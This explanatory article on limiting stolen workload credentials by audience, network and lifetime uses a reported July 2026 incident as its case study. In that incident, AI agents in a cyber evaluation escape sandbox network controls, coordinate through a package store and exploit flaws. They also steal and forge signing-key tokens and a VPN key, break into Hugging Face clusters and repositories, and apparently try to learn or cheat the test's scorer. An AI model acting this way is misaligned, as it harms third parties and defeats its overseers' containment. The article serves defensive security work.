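# Credential Scoping for AI Workloads: How Audience, Network Location and Lifetime Limit Stolen Credentials

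## What is a workload credential, and what decides what a thief can do with it?

A workload is a running program or container, and a workload credential is data that a service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. Credential scoping limits which services accept a credential, which actions it allows, which networks or machines it can be used from, and when it expires. Scoping matters particularly to AI developers because their training and evaluation workloads hold credentials for package stores, storage, clusters and cloud accounts, and an AI agent that runs commands inside such a workload can often read them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on a July 2026 incident that agents it was evaluating got hold of credentials belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used some of them to obtain others.

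A thief here is anyone or anything that uses a credential for a purpose its owner did not intend. This includes an outsider who copies a token out of a log file, and an agent that finds a password in its own container and tries it somewhere else.

A container might host one evaluation run, meaning one execution of one test by one or more agents. It must download a software package from an internal package store and, at the end, write a result file to a results store. Before either store carries out a request, it must authenticate the caller, which establishes who is calling, and authorize the request, which establishes whether that caller may perform this action on this resource. A store can authenticate correctly but authorize wrongly, for instance by identifying the container and then letting it overwrite the results of every other run.

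### The kinds of credential

The simplest arrangement is to put a password in the container. An API key works in much the same way. It is a long random string that a service gives to a program, and the service looks it up in its own records to find the account it belongs to. Both stay the same until someone changes them. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force on current industry practice, gives two objections to such stored secrets. Someone has to distribute and replace them, manually or with purpose-built automation, and anyone who steals one can impersonate the workload.

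A bearer token works for whoever holds it, with no further proof. Passwords and API keys are also bearer credentials by that definition, but "token" usually means a temporary credential from an issuer, the service that creates and signs credentials. Bearer tokens can leak through environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho single these out because monitoring and debugging tools often capture them and send them outside the workload. Anyone who obtains a copy of a token can replay it from any location for the rest of its lifetime, which is the time between a credential's issue and its expiry.

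A certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, and the workload keeps the matching private key. When the workload connects to a service, it signs fresh data with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. Because of this check, called proof of possession, a thief who copies only the certificate can't use it without the private key, which never crosses the network. A thief who can run commands in the workload's container may be able to copy the private key as well, so the protection depends on where that key is stored.

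Unlike other credentials, a signing key is never presented by the container. The issuer uses it to make tokens. Whoever steals it can write tokens with any name, permissions and expiry date, and services that accept the issuer's signatures will treat those tokens as genuine. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), an initial public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020. The attackers forged signed identity statements and so bypassed multifactor authentication. An evaluation container does not need a signing key and should receive only the tokens the issuer makes with it.

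### An identity without a stored secret

To get a temporary token from an issuer, a container must first prove its identity. It can do this without a stored secret because the platform that started the container already has a record of it.

Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, shows the sequence. It runs containers in units called pods, on physical or virtual machines called nodes.

1. The Kubernetes program on the node asks the cluster's control server for a token that describes the new pod: its name, its node, and the service account (Kubernetes' term for a workload's identity) under which it runs. The control server signs the token.
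2. The same program starts the pod and places the token in a file that the container can read.
3. The container sends this platform token to a second issuer, the one whose tokens the package store accepts.
4. The second issuer verifies the cluster's signature and compares the token's contents with a rule that an administrator wrote earlier. If they match, it returns a temporary access token.
5. The container presents the access token to the package store.

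Other platforms handle the first two steps differently. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a local service recognises the workload by its process attributes or by labels from the cluster manager, so the workload doesn't need an existing secret to request a credential. Cloud providers commonly deliver temporary credentials through the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where its software can also get configuration data.

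The administrator's rule in step 4 largely determines which workloads can get a token and what that token allows. OpenAI runs this kind of exchange for customers whose programs call its models, and its documentation gives an example using GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software. The incoming token contains the name of its issuer, the code repository and the branch. The customer's rule accepts the token only if it has the right issuer, has a subject that begins with the right repository, and names that repository's main branch. Without the third condition, a job on any branch would qualify. The customer can also attach permissions to the rule, which can only narrow what the resulting token allows. If two active rules match the same request, OpenAI refuses the request rather than combining the rules.

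The exchange removes the permanent secret from the container, but code inside can still access the temporary ones. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho tell implementers to assume that flaws in an application can expose its credentials even where the platform isolates workloads correctly. An agent with a command line can usually read a file in its own container without exploiting a flaw, so the important question is what the access token lets it do.

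### Inside a token

Many access tokens follow a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined as an internet standard. An invented token for the package download might have this content:

```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example",
  "sub": "evaluation/run-4127",
  "aud": "https://packages.example",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "permissions": "packages:read"
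}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer. The subject, `sub`, is the party that the token describes, here one evaluation run. The audience, `aud`, is the service or services for which the issuer made the token, and a service that does not find its own name there must reject it. The issue time, `iat`, is noon UTC on 7 October 2026, and the expiry time, `exp`, is one hour later. Both are given in seconds since the start of 1970. Services may allow a few minutes' grace for differences between clocks. The standard does not define the last field, so the issuer and the package store would have to agree on what it means.

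Two further parts complete the token. A short header names the signing method. The issuer then encodes the header $H$ and the content $P$ as plain text, joins them with a full stop, and computes a signature over the result with its signing key $k$:

$$\text{token} = H \,.\, P \,.\, \mathrm{Sign}_k(H \,.\, P)$$

If a thief changes `run-4127` to `run-4128`, or moves the expiry by a second, the signature no longer matches. But anyone who holds an ordinary signed token can decode it and see which service it is for and when it expires.

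Jones and colleagues made all of the standard's fields optional because different applications need different ones, so a token with no audience or expiry can still be well formed. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft would require tokens in US federal systems to include an issuer, a subject or client, an audience, an issue time, a validity period, a signature, a unique identifier to guard against replay, and the time the user or program last authenticated.

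### Which requests succeed

Some of the limits on a credential are written into the credential itself, and the rest are set in the service's policy. A plain API key is just a string, so all of its limits are in the policy. An administrator can tighten the policy at any time, which affects tokens already issued, but the content of a signed token can't be changed without making a new one.

For the container's download, the checks might fall out as follows.

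| Check | What the package store compares | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signature with the issuer's public key | The store's list of accepted issuers and keys |
| Time | The expiry with the current time | The token |
| Audience | The audience field with the store's own name | The token |
| Permissions | The requested action and resource with what this subject may do | The token, the store's policy, or both |
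| Location (if any) | The caller's network address or machine with an allowed list | Usually the store's policy |
| Key (if any) | A fresh signature from the caller with the key tied to the token | The token identifies the key; the policy demands the proof |

A request succeeds only if the signature, time, audience, permissions, and any location or key check all pass. If the agent sends the download token to the results store, the token has a genuine signature and has not reached the end of its one-hour lifetime, but a store that checks the audience will refuse it because the audience is wrong. To write its result, the container needs a second token with the results store as its audience.

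The limit in that example works only if the service checks the audience, and a check can be missing for several reasons. One is that, under the token standard, software must ignore any field it does not understand unless an application has its own requirements. If the package store were not programmed to handle the invented `permissions` field, it would ignore the "read" limit and apply whatever its own policy allows that subject.

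Kubernetes can tie a token to a particular pod, so that deleting the pod cancels the token. But Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho note that a service will detect the cancellation only if it checks the token with the cluster. A service that verifies only the signature and expiry will accept the token until it expires. Similarly, they note that a server has to check the value of the software branch field, because a server that only confirms the field is present may give an untrusted branch the same access as a protected one.

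In the most damaging case, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe, foreign attackers used a cloud vendor's stolen commercial signing key to make tokens for email systems. Services were supposed to accept that key only in the vendor's commercial environments and refuse it for enterprise and government systems. The mail systems did not enforce this restriction, so the tokens worked, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. Enforcing it would probably have kept them out of those mailboxes.

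The same draft recommends that authorization systems consider the context in which someone presents a token as well as the token's validity. The location check is one way to do this. A bearer token doesn't change when it is stolen, so to detect the theft, a service has to check something outside the token, such as the network the request came from.

### Reach: what one credential leads to

The permissions on a credential describe what it allows directly. A thief cares about more than that, because one of those direct actions may be opening a store that holds other credentials. The reach of a credential is everything a holder can do with it, including obtaining further credentials. If $D(c)$ stands for the actions that credential $c$ allows directly, and $K(c)$ for the further credentials that those actions yield and that the holder can actually use, then

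$$R(c) = D(c) \cup \bigcup_{k \in K(c)} R(k)$$

A thief can do everything the stolen credential allows, plus everything allowed by the other credentials it leads to, whether directly or through a chain of others.

A token's label can be a poor guide to what a thief can do with it, as two invented tokens show. Token A gives read-only access to one folder of 30 settings files. Token B is an administrator token for a disposable test database. Its holder can read, change and delete every record and rewrite the database's settings. The records are made up, the database contains no credentials, no other workload uses it, and its administrator cannot create credentials for other services.

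A needs more guarding than B, even though B has stronger permissions. B's reach is complete control of one worthless database. One of A's 30 files is an old script in which its author left an API key, and that key can read and overwrite the results of all 500 evaluation runs in the results store. A's reach is therefore the 30 files plus all 500 sets of results, which a thief could falsify even though A itself cannot write anything.

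The chain can be cut in several places. Someone can delete the key from the script and cancel it, though A still gives access to its 30 files. An administrator can narrow A to the one file the container needs, provided the key is not in that file. Or the results store can refuse the API key unless the request comes from a particular network. The agent can then still read the key but cannot use it from inside the evaluation container, so the key is no longer in $K(A)$. Each link in the chain is a separate request that has to pass the acceptance rule, so a limit on the second credential can make up for carelessness with the first.

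Some credentials have little direct use and exist to obtain others. In the Kubernetes sequence, the package store would reject the platform token, but the second issuer exchanges it for a token that the package store accepts. Similarly, a program exchanges a refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires. A signing key is the extreme case, because its holder can make any token the issuer could have made, and so can do whatever the services that accept that issuer's tokens allow.

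Reach is also harder to determine than permissions. An operator can usually look up what a token allows by reading the token and the service's policy. To know the token's reach, the operator would also have to know what is in every file the token opens, and the reach changes whenever somebody saves another key in one of those files.

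## What did AI agents do with the credentials they obtained in July 2026?

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents in several evaluation runs got out to the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets uploaded by users. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker's pod to administrative access on several clusters. They first got in through software flaws, then relied mostly on credentials. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

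The agents shared what they found with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, so a credential found in one run could spread to any of the others.

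Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test by stealing its solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Either way, the agents used the credentials to try to get a better test score.

### The package-store credential at OpenAI

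OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, so that containers could install software without contacting the public internet. Many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI described it as a "reader" credential in its event log, but agents also used it to leave notes for each other in the store, without exploiting any flaw. The first request for a missing file appeared on May 12, and the notes grew into a message board.

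On June 26 an agent used the shared credential to get a genuine refresh token. Because of a flaw in its token renewal, Artifactory then returned an administrator token with a valid signature. OpenAI puts this at 20:15 UTC. By 20:37 agents had created two local accounts with administrator rights, which let them get back in without the original token. Over the following week they installed plugins that ran commands inside Artifactory.

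OpenAI had a chance to stop this early. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and responders found the unauthorized account and plugins only while restoring it on July 5.

OpenAI took the compromised deployment offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable token functions. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached a public bug tracker through the rebuilt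 Artifactory.

The agents used a different flaw this time and no longer needed the shared credential. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, even though it had already taken control of the virtual machine under its sandbox. The agent then went through Artifactory, which could make outside connections that the sandbox couldn't. Removing a credential from the workloads did not help much while the service would still act on requests from callers who had none.

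The rebuilt store also issued credentials to anonymous callers. On July 9 agents obtained access tokens from it that were valid for one year, the longest reported lifetime of any token in the incident. OpenAI reports that later attempts to obtain administrator rights failed, and the year-long tokens were less useful to the agents than the few minutes of administrator access they had in June. They became administrators again on July 13, when another flaw let them run code inside Artifactory and steal its signing key. They used the key to forge an administrator token and listed the store's users, groups and permissions.

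### Leaked user tokens and a worker's environment

In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet and used them to send write requests and create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion.

On July 9, agents found a leaked credential for an account on a third-party storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They uploaded their first file 45 minutes later and used the account until July 13 to store payloads, responses from other services and more credentials. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the platform beyond the use of that one account.

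At 09:41 UTC on July 10, an agent found 14 valid user tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that they had write access, and posted them to the message board. The tokens belonged to ordinary users, so OpenAI could not have narrowed their scope or cancelled them. User tokens do not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but agents could use them to upload datasets that Hugging Face's own workers would open.

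On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how production workers handled files. At 04:38 UTC one of the workers returned its environment variables, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. At that point, no agent had run a command on a Hugging Face machine. By 05:04 the credentials were on the message board.

Agents in other runs picked up the credentials from the board. One used a production token to query Hugging Face's public dataset service through outside websites, and so obtained a pair of cloud storage credentials. It told the others that the pair worked and which storage bucket it opened. The token belonged to a worker inside Hugging Face's production systems, but the public service accepted it in a request from outside. A check on network location might have blocked that request. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board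 to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

### From one worker to several clusters

An agent first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on July 11, through a flaw in how the worker processed dataset settings. Agents then ran a control script on more and more workers. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on July 11, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

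Each copy of the script collected its node's temporary credentials from the metadata service and uploaded them to a dataset that was public at the time. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent tested such credentials on the cluster. They identified the caller as a production node and let it read that node and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests to list resources more widely or to read Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

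Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* lists the cloud policy on the node's role among the controls that held. The policy blocked every attempt to change anything, so the agent could only map the cloud account. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a credential store denied 84 operations. Both are secondary accounts of Hugging Face's own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

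Trackr's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which follows the credentials through Hugging Face's timeline, describes how another agent got much further with the same kind of node credential. The agent identified itself to the cluster's control server as the node and asked for tokens belonging to a storage driver, the component that connects disks to pods. The server issued tokens valid for 24 hours. The storage driver's service account had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and the agent used that permission to start a pod with access to the node's whole file system. From there it took full control of the node and spread to eleven nodes in all.

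The two agents seem to have had different results because they made different requests. The first asked to read secrets as the node, which the node was not allowed to do, while the second asked for another identity's token, which the node could get. The node credential allowed few actions directly, but it could be used to get a token that allowed creating pods across the cluster.

In OpenAI's shorter account, which agrees in outline, an agent on a worker requested tokens and took control of a production node. Shortly before midnight on July 11, the main research-model agent used a worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to a connector, part of the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. The connector's credential let the agent list about 54 clusters and other Kubernetes destinations.

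The accounts differ on how much this credential allowed. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which was used to read an inventory. Trackr quotes Hugging Face as finding that the agent became an administrator on two clusters within one second. It explains that several clusters shared the connector's credential, which belonged to the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. Early on July 12, one agent went beyond reading and created a pod with control over its node in a connected sandbox cluster, and another agent created a pod in a second connected cluster.

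It took 13 hours to get from the first command on one worker to administrative and node-level access across several clusters. The storage driver's tokens were valid for almost twice that long.

### What the cluster's secrets opened

One of the Secrets that agents read held 136 keys, according to Trackr, and the company whose VPN Hugging Face used gives the same number in its statement on the incident. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts twelve steps in the agents' path through Hugging Face's credentials. The agents read something in ten of those steps and made tokens with what they had already read in the other two.

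Agents extracted **the VPN key** at 20:18 UTC on July 11. Hugging Face used this key to add automated testing machines to its private network. The key was reusable, so anyone with a copy could add any number of machines. Tailscale (2026), the VPN company, reports that the key was copied into sandboxes outside Hugging Face and used over several days to enroll 181 devices. Each device got the same access as a testing machine. Tailscale found no flaw in its product. It wrote that a reusable key did not need to be in the store, because the testing machines could have proved their identity through their cloud provider.

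Hugging Face had restricted its code repositories by network location, but the VPN key let agents send requests from an address that the network check allowed. Late on July 12, agents used the key to join the network from a sandbox on Modal, a cloud service unconnected with Hugging Face. Less than two hours later, they were downloading source code. According to OpenAI, they took four private repositories in total.

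Agents also found a signing key that some of Hugging Face's services trusted. At 09:50 UTC on July 12, they confirmed that a token they had forged with it worked on an internal storage service. An agent running in the Modal sandbox then used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. Trackr reports that the customer content agents reached consisted of five datasets. The datasets' names suggest cybersecurity tests.

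On July 13, agents used a stolen **code-repository key** to change a private repository, open a draft request to merge the change, and start the repository's automated tests, which contacted an outside address. A separate execution policy blocked malicious edits to the build scripts, according to Trackr. The draft was closed without a merge or release. This limit partly held. It kept the agents' changes out of production but let the automated tests run code for them.

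Agents also took database passwords, cloud keys, dozens of keys for third-party services and tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They used the messaging tokens to search the company's Slack for information about their test, as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes.

Hugging Face's detection system linked the suspicious events, but Trackr reports that the system neither raised the alert's priority nor called the on-call team. Hugging Face ended the access by revoking and replacing the affected credentials and rebuilding the compromised nodes, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company also reported that it had begun replacing other secrets as a precaution and had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets.

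*Swarm traces* describes over 80,000 payloads, found in September, that agents had left on a public link-shortening site. Some contained Hugging Face keys. Anyone could have collected the keys before then, but Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked them in July.

### The July 19 escalation inside OpenAI

On July 19, some of OpenAI's agents broke further into its research systems, before the company knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI treats this break-in as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

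In one evaluation run, agents found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without signing in. They recovered the key and used it to forge an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. This was apparently the key stolen on July 13. If so, OpenAI's package store still accepted tokens signed with that key six days after the theft, and agents from a different model and a different run could use it without repeating the original break-in.

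Agents also exploited a recently published operating system flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the node it ran on. They read a compromised worker's files and took tokens for the platform that builds and tests software for OpenAI's research environment. They used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets service, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the security monitoring tool. They became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and created network entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

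The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual identity-related requests. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Early on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages.

OpenAI then discovered the connection to Hugging Face when it found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation.

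### The credentials in order

The table lists the main credentials, from the shared package-store credential to the cloud credentials of July 19. Most of their lifetimes are not public, and OpenAI describes no case in which an agent lost access because a credential expired. Where a credential was stopped, the cause was a limit on permissions, a separate policy, or people revoking it and shutting systems down.

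| Credential | Source | Lifetime | Where agents used it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI gave it to many workloads | Not stated; in use from at least May to July 5 | OpenAI's package store | OpenAI revoked it and removed it from new workloads on July 5–6 |
| Artifactory administrator token and accounts | A flaw in token renewal, June 26 | Token not stated; accounts lasted until removal | OpenAI's package store | OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 |
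| Anonymous Artifactory tokens | The rebuilt store, July 9 | One year | OpenAI's package store | Attempts to gain administrator rights failed; OpenAI blocked workloads' access to the store in its July 20 response |
| Organization 1 account credential | A public archive of pasted text | Not stated | Third-party storage, July 9–13 | Not stated; OpenAI began removing the files on July 20 |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset, July 10 | Not stated | Hugging Face's public platform | Not stated for these tokens |
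| Worker's production credentials | A worker's environment variables, July 11 | Not stated | Dataset service and cloud storage | Hugging Face revoked affected credentials |
| Temporary node credentials | The metadata service | Temporary; length not stated | Hugging Face's cluster and cloud account | The cluster refused wider listings and secrets, and the cloud refused changes; requests for other identities' tokens succeeded |
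| Storage driver's tokens | The control server, on a node's request | 24 hours | Creating pods in the cluster | No limit reported before Hugging Face's cleanup |
| Connector credential | A cluster secret, July 11 | Not stated | Administrative access to clusters | Hugging Face revoked affected credentials |
| VPN key | The 136-key secret, July 11 | Reusable; expiry not stated | 181 enrollments from outside sandboxes | Hugging Face revoked affected credentials |
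| Hugging Face signing key | A cluster secret | Until services stop trusting it | Forged tokens for internal storage | Hugging Face replaced the key |
| Code-repository key | A cluster secret, July 11 | Not stated | Private repositories | A policy blocked edits to build scripts; nobody merged the change |
| Artifactory signing key | Code execution in the store, July 13; leftover files, July 19 | Until the store stops trusting it | Forged administrator tokens | OpenAI's shutdown and rebuild from July 19–20 |
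| OpenAI build-platform tokens and cloud credentials | The build-platform tokens came from a worker's files, July 19 | Not stated | The cloud credentials read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's responders stopped the runs and rebuilt the systems |

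## Why is a short lifetime not enough?

A credential with an expiry time eventually stops working even if nobody notices that it leaked. An agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. If those tokens had expired an hour after issue, they would very likely have been useless by the time the agent found them.

Short lifetimes also help with untracked copies of credentials. Besides logs and debugging tools, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho point to backups, snapshots and images, which may capture credentials that a platform writes to durable storage. An operator can rarely find every copy, but expiry makes them all unusable. Expiry also limits how long a thief can use a copied token after responders remove the thief from the machine.

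Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend short-lived credentials for workloads partly because they reduce the need for a separate way to revoke tokens. They also advise that a token should not remain valid after its workload ends, so a two-hour lifetime is too long for a one-hour job.

The theft from a Hugging Face worker on July 11 shows how much this can matter. The stolen production credentials reached the agents' message board 26 minutes after the worker returned them. Suppose that a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime $T$, and somebody tries to use the copy after a delay $d$. The chance that it still works is

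$$\Pr(\text{still valid}) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

After a delay of 26 minutes, the chance that a token is still valid is 96% for a 12-hour token, 57% for a one-hour token and zero for a five-minute token. Five-minute tokens would have expired before any other agent could read the post.

### One stolen copy, or control of the workload

That calculation assumes that a thief can copy a token only once, but an agent that runs commands inside the workload can come back for another at any time. A workload that runs longer than its token lasts needs a way to get a new one, and code inside the workload can usually get one the same way.

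In Kubernetes, an agent with access to a pod's token file can get each new token by reading the file again. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet, a program that runs on each node, requests a new token once the current one has passed 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, then puts it where the pod can read it. The agent doesn't need to request anything itself, so the issuer receives only an ordinary renewal request.

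For a single theft at time $s$ after issue, the thief has $T - s$ left. If every moment is equally likely, the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-s)\,ds = \frac{T}{2}$$

Early renewal slightly increases the time a thief can use a stolen token. If the platform replaces the token at 80% of its lifetime, the file never holds one older than $0.8T$, and a thief who copies it at a random moment has $0.6T$ left to use it on average, or 36 minutes for a one-hour token. Replacing the token in the file does not cancel the old one, so the thief's copy works until it expires.

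A thief who controls the workload for a period $D$ can collect a fresh token just before losing control, which gives them access for at most $D + T$. The table uses a $D$ of 13 hours, roughly the time the agents took to get from one Hugging Face worker to administrative access on several clusters.

| Token lifetime $T$ | Single theft, longest access | Single theft, average access | Control for 13 hours, longest access |
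|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 13 hours 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 14 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 25 hours |

Shortening the lifetime from 12 hours to five minutes cuts the time a token stolen once stays usable by a factor of 144, but it cuts the access of a thief in control of the workload by a little under half. For that thief, going from one hour to five minutes takes only 55 minutes off 14 hours of access. The remaining time is almost entirely $D$, which depends on how quickly somebody notices and removes the thief. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That could shorten $D$, which doesn't depend on token lifetimes.

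Even $D + T$ is too low a limit if the thief can take away a credential that yields new tokens. In the Kubernetes exchange described earlier, the container trades a platform token for an access token. A thief could copy the platform token just before losing control of the container, then exchange it just before it expires. If $T_p$ and $T_a$ are the two lifetimes, the limit becomes $D + T_p + T_a$, or 15 hours when both tokens last one hour. The second issuer can prevent this by checking with the cluster that the pod still exists before making the exchange. A stolen refresh token can be worse, because a thief may be able to renew access from somewhere else for as long as the issuer accepts it.

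The agents had several sources of new credentials in July. Each additional worker supplied another set of temporary node credentials, which could yield new service-account tokens. As noze notes, once the agents had Hugging Face's signing key, they could make their own short-lived tokens instead of stealing them, so the issuer's normal token lifetime had no effect.

A proposal from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, limits how many times an agent can renew its five-minute token, and each renewal must keep the same permissions or narrow them. If tokens last $T$ and the limit is $n$ renewals, access from one starting token ends after at most $(n+1)T$. But a legitimate 13-hour job with five-minute tokens needs at least 155 renewals, and a thief who takes over near the start can use nearly all of them. The limit is more useful for short jobs whose length the operator knows in advance,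 provided the thief can't get a new starting token.

### What a thief can do before expiry

The agents' control script on Hugging Face's workers checked for new instructions every five seconds. At one command per check, that allows 720 commands in an hour, 60 in five minutes and 12 in one minute. The whole group of agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour over July 11, and reading a stored password may take only one action.

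If that password has no expiry date, the thief no longer needs the token that opened the store, so a token valid for one minute can lead to access that lasts for months. In the notation used earlier for reach, when credential $c$ expires, the thief loses $D(c)$, the actions that $c$ allowed directly, but keeps $R(k)$ for every other credential $k$ that it has already copied and that still works.

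For example, agents used Hugging Face's VPN key to enroll a sandbox almost 27 hours after extracting it. A one-hour token that opened the cluster secret holding the key would have expired more than 25 hours before the enrollment. The code-repository key, which agents found the same evening as the VPN key, still worked on July 13.

A thief can also use a stolen credential to create new, lasting access. On June 26, agents created the first of their administrator accounts in OpenAI's package store 13 minutes after they obtained an administrator token, and the access lasted nine days. A 15-minute token lifetime would not have prevented this. A five-minute lifetime might have forced the agents to hurry or to obtain another token, but creating an account can take much less than 13 minutes. The one-year tokens from the rebuilt store never gave the agents as much access.

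An administrator who shortens a token's lifetime should therefore check whether the token can read long-lived secrets or create accounts, keys or other tokens. If it can do either, the shorter lifetime may have little effect on a thief who acts quickly.

### Cancelling a token early

A service can check a token's signature and expiry without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works when the issuer is unavailable, but a service that checks nothing else will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The issuer could replace its signing key and have every service stop accepting the old one, but that would also invalidate every legitimate workload's token.

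The alternative is an online check, in which the service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. Cancellation then takes effect at the next check. If the service saves each result for five minutes to reduce traffic, a token can work for up to five minutes after it is cancelled. When the service can't reach the issuer, it must either reject every token, which causes an outage, or accept tokens that may have been cancelled.

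Both behaviours can apply to the same Kubernetes token when it is tied to a pod. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the token contains the pod's name and unique identifier, and that the cluster's control server checks both. Starting a new pod with the same name therefore does not make a deleted pod's token valid again.

While Kubernetes is still deleting a pod, the control server starts refusing the pod's token 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time. That is typically the time the server accepted the delete request plus the pod's shutdown period. With a 30-second shutdown period, the token could keep working for up to 90 seconds after the request. An outside service can detect the deletion only by sending the token to the control server through the TokenReview interface.

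Kubernetes has no specific way to cancel one of these tokens, so an operator who no longer trusts a token has to delete its pod, which may interrupt a training job. The token also names the pod's node, but the control server does not check that the node still exists, so responders who remove a compromised node need to delete its pods as well. Newer versions of Kubernetes can issue tokens tied directly to a node, which stop working when an administrator deletes the node's record.

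Deleting the pod also does not by itself invalidate an access token that another issuer has already given in exchange for the pod's credential. That token has its own expiry time, and the package store or cloud account that accepts it may never contact the cluster.

Cloud platforms often let a workload take on a role, a named set of permissions, for a temporary session. If the platform checks the role's policy on every request, an administrator can cancel existing sessions by adding a rule that refuses any credential issued before a chosen time. The administrator doesn't have to know which session leaked. Legitimate workloads with older sessions then have to get new ones. A thief who still controls a workload can also get a new session, which the rule will allow because it was issued after the chosen time. Responders should cut off the thief's source of new credentials before they cancel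 the old ones, or they may have to cancel sessions again.

OpenAI describes the same problem in the July 19 break-in. Because the agents could forge new administrator tokens for the package store, they did not need to keep a hidden program running there. Cancelling any one token would have done little while the store still trusted the key used to sign them.

The Cloud Security Alliance proposal would let an operator cancel a single token, every token for one agent or task, or every token in a chain passed from agent to agent. Its target is for a cancellation to reach all services in under 30 seconds. An attacker issuing one command every five seconds could still run several in that time, and the 30 seconds start only when somebody decides to cancel.

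### Default lifetimes and what shorter ones cost

By default, an automatically mounted Kubernetes pod token lasts one hour. Operators can request a different lifetime for tokens they configure themselves, and one Kubernetes example uses two hours. When an operator requests a token by hand, the server may issue one with a shorter or longer lifetime than requested. An example SPIFFE token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft lasts five minutes.

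A token's nominal lifetime can be misleading. One example token in the Kubernetes documentation expires 365 days after issue, although its `warnafter` field is set to about one hour after issue. The long expiry is probably meant to keep older programs working if they never reload their tokens, but a stolen copy could be useful for up to a year. Operators should check the `exp` field of a token from their own cluster rather than rely on the default.

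Some clusters also contain tokens that never expire. Versions of Kubernetes before 1.22 created them automatically, and administrators can still create them manually. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes by default invalidates automatically created tokens after a year without use and deletes them after another year without use. This clean-up does not cover manually created tokens, and a thief who regularly used an automatically created one would prevent its removal.

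Shorter lifetimes mean more requests to the issuer and less time to recover when it fails. The next table shows the effect in a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 workloads, each with one token that the platform renews at 80% of its lifetime.

| Token lifetime | Renewal interval | Time left when renewal is due | Average renewals per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
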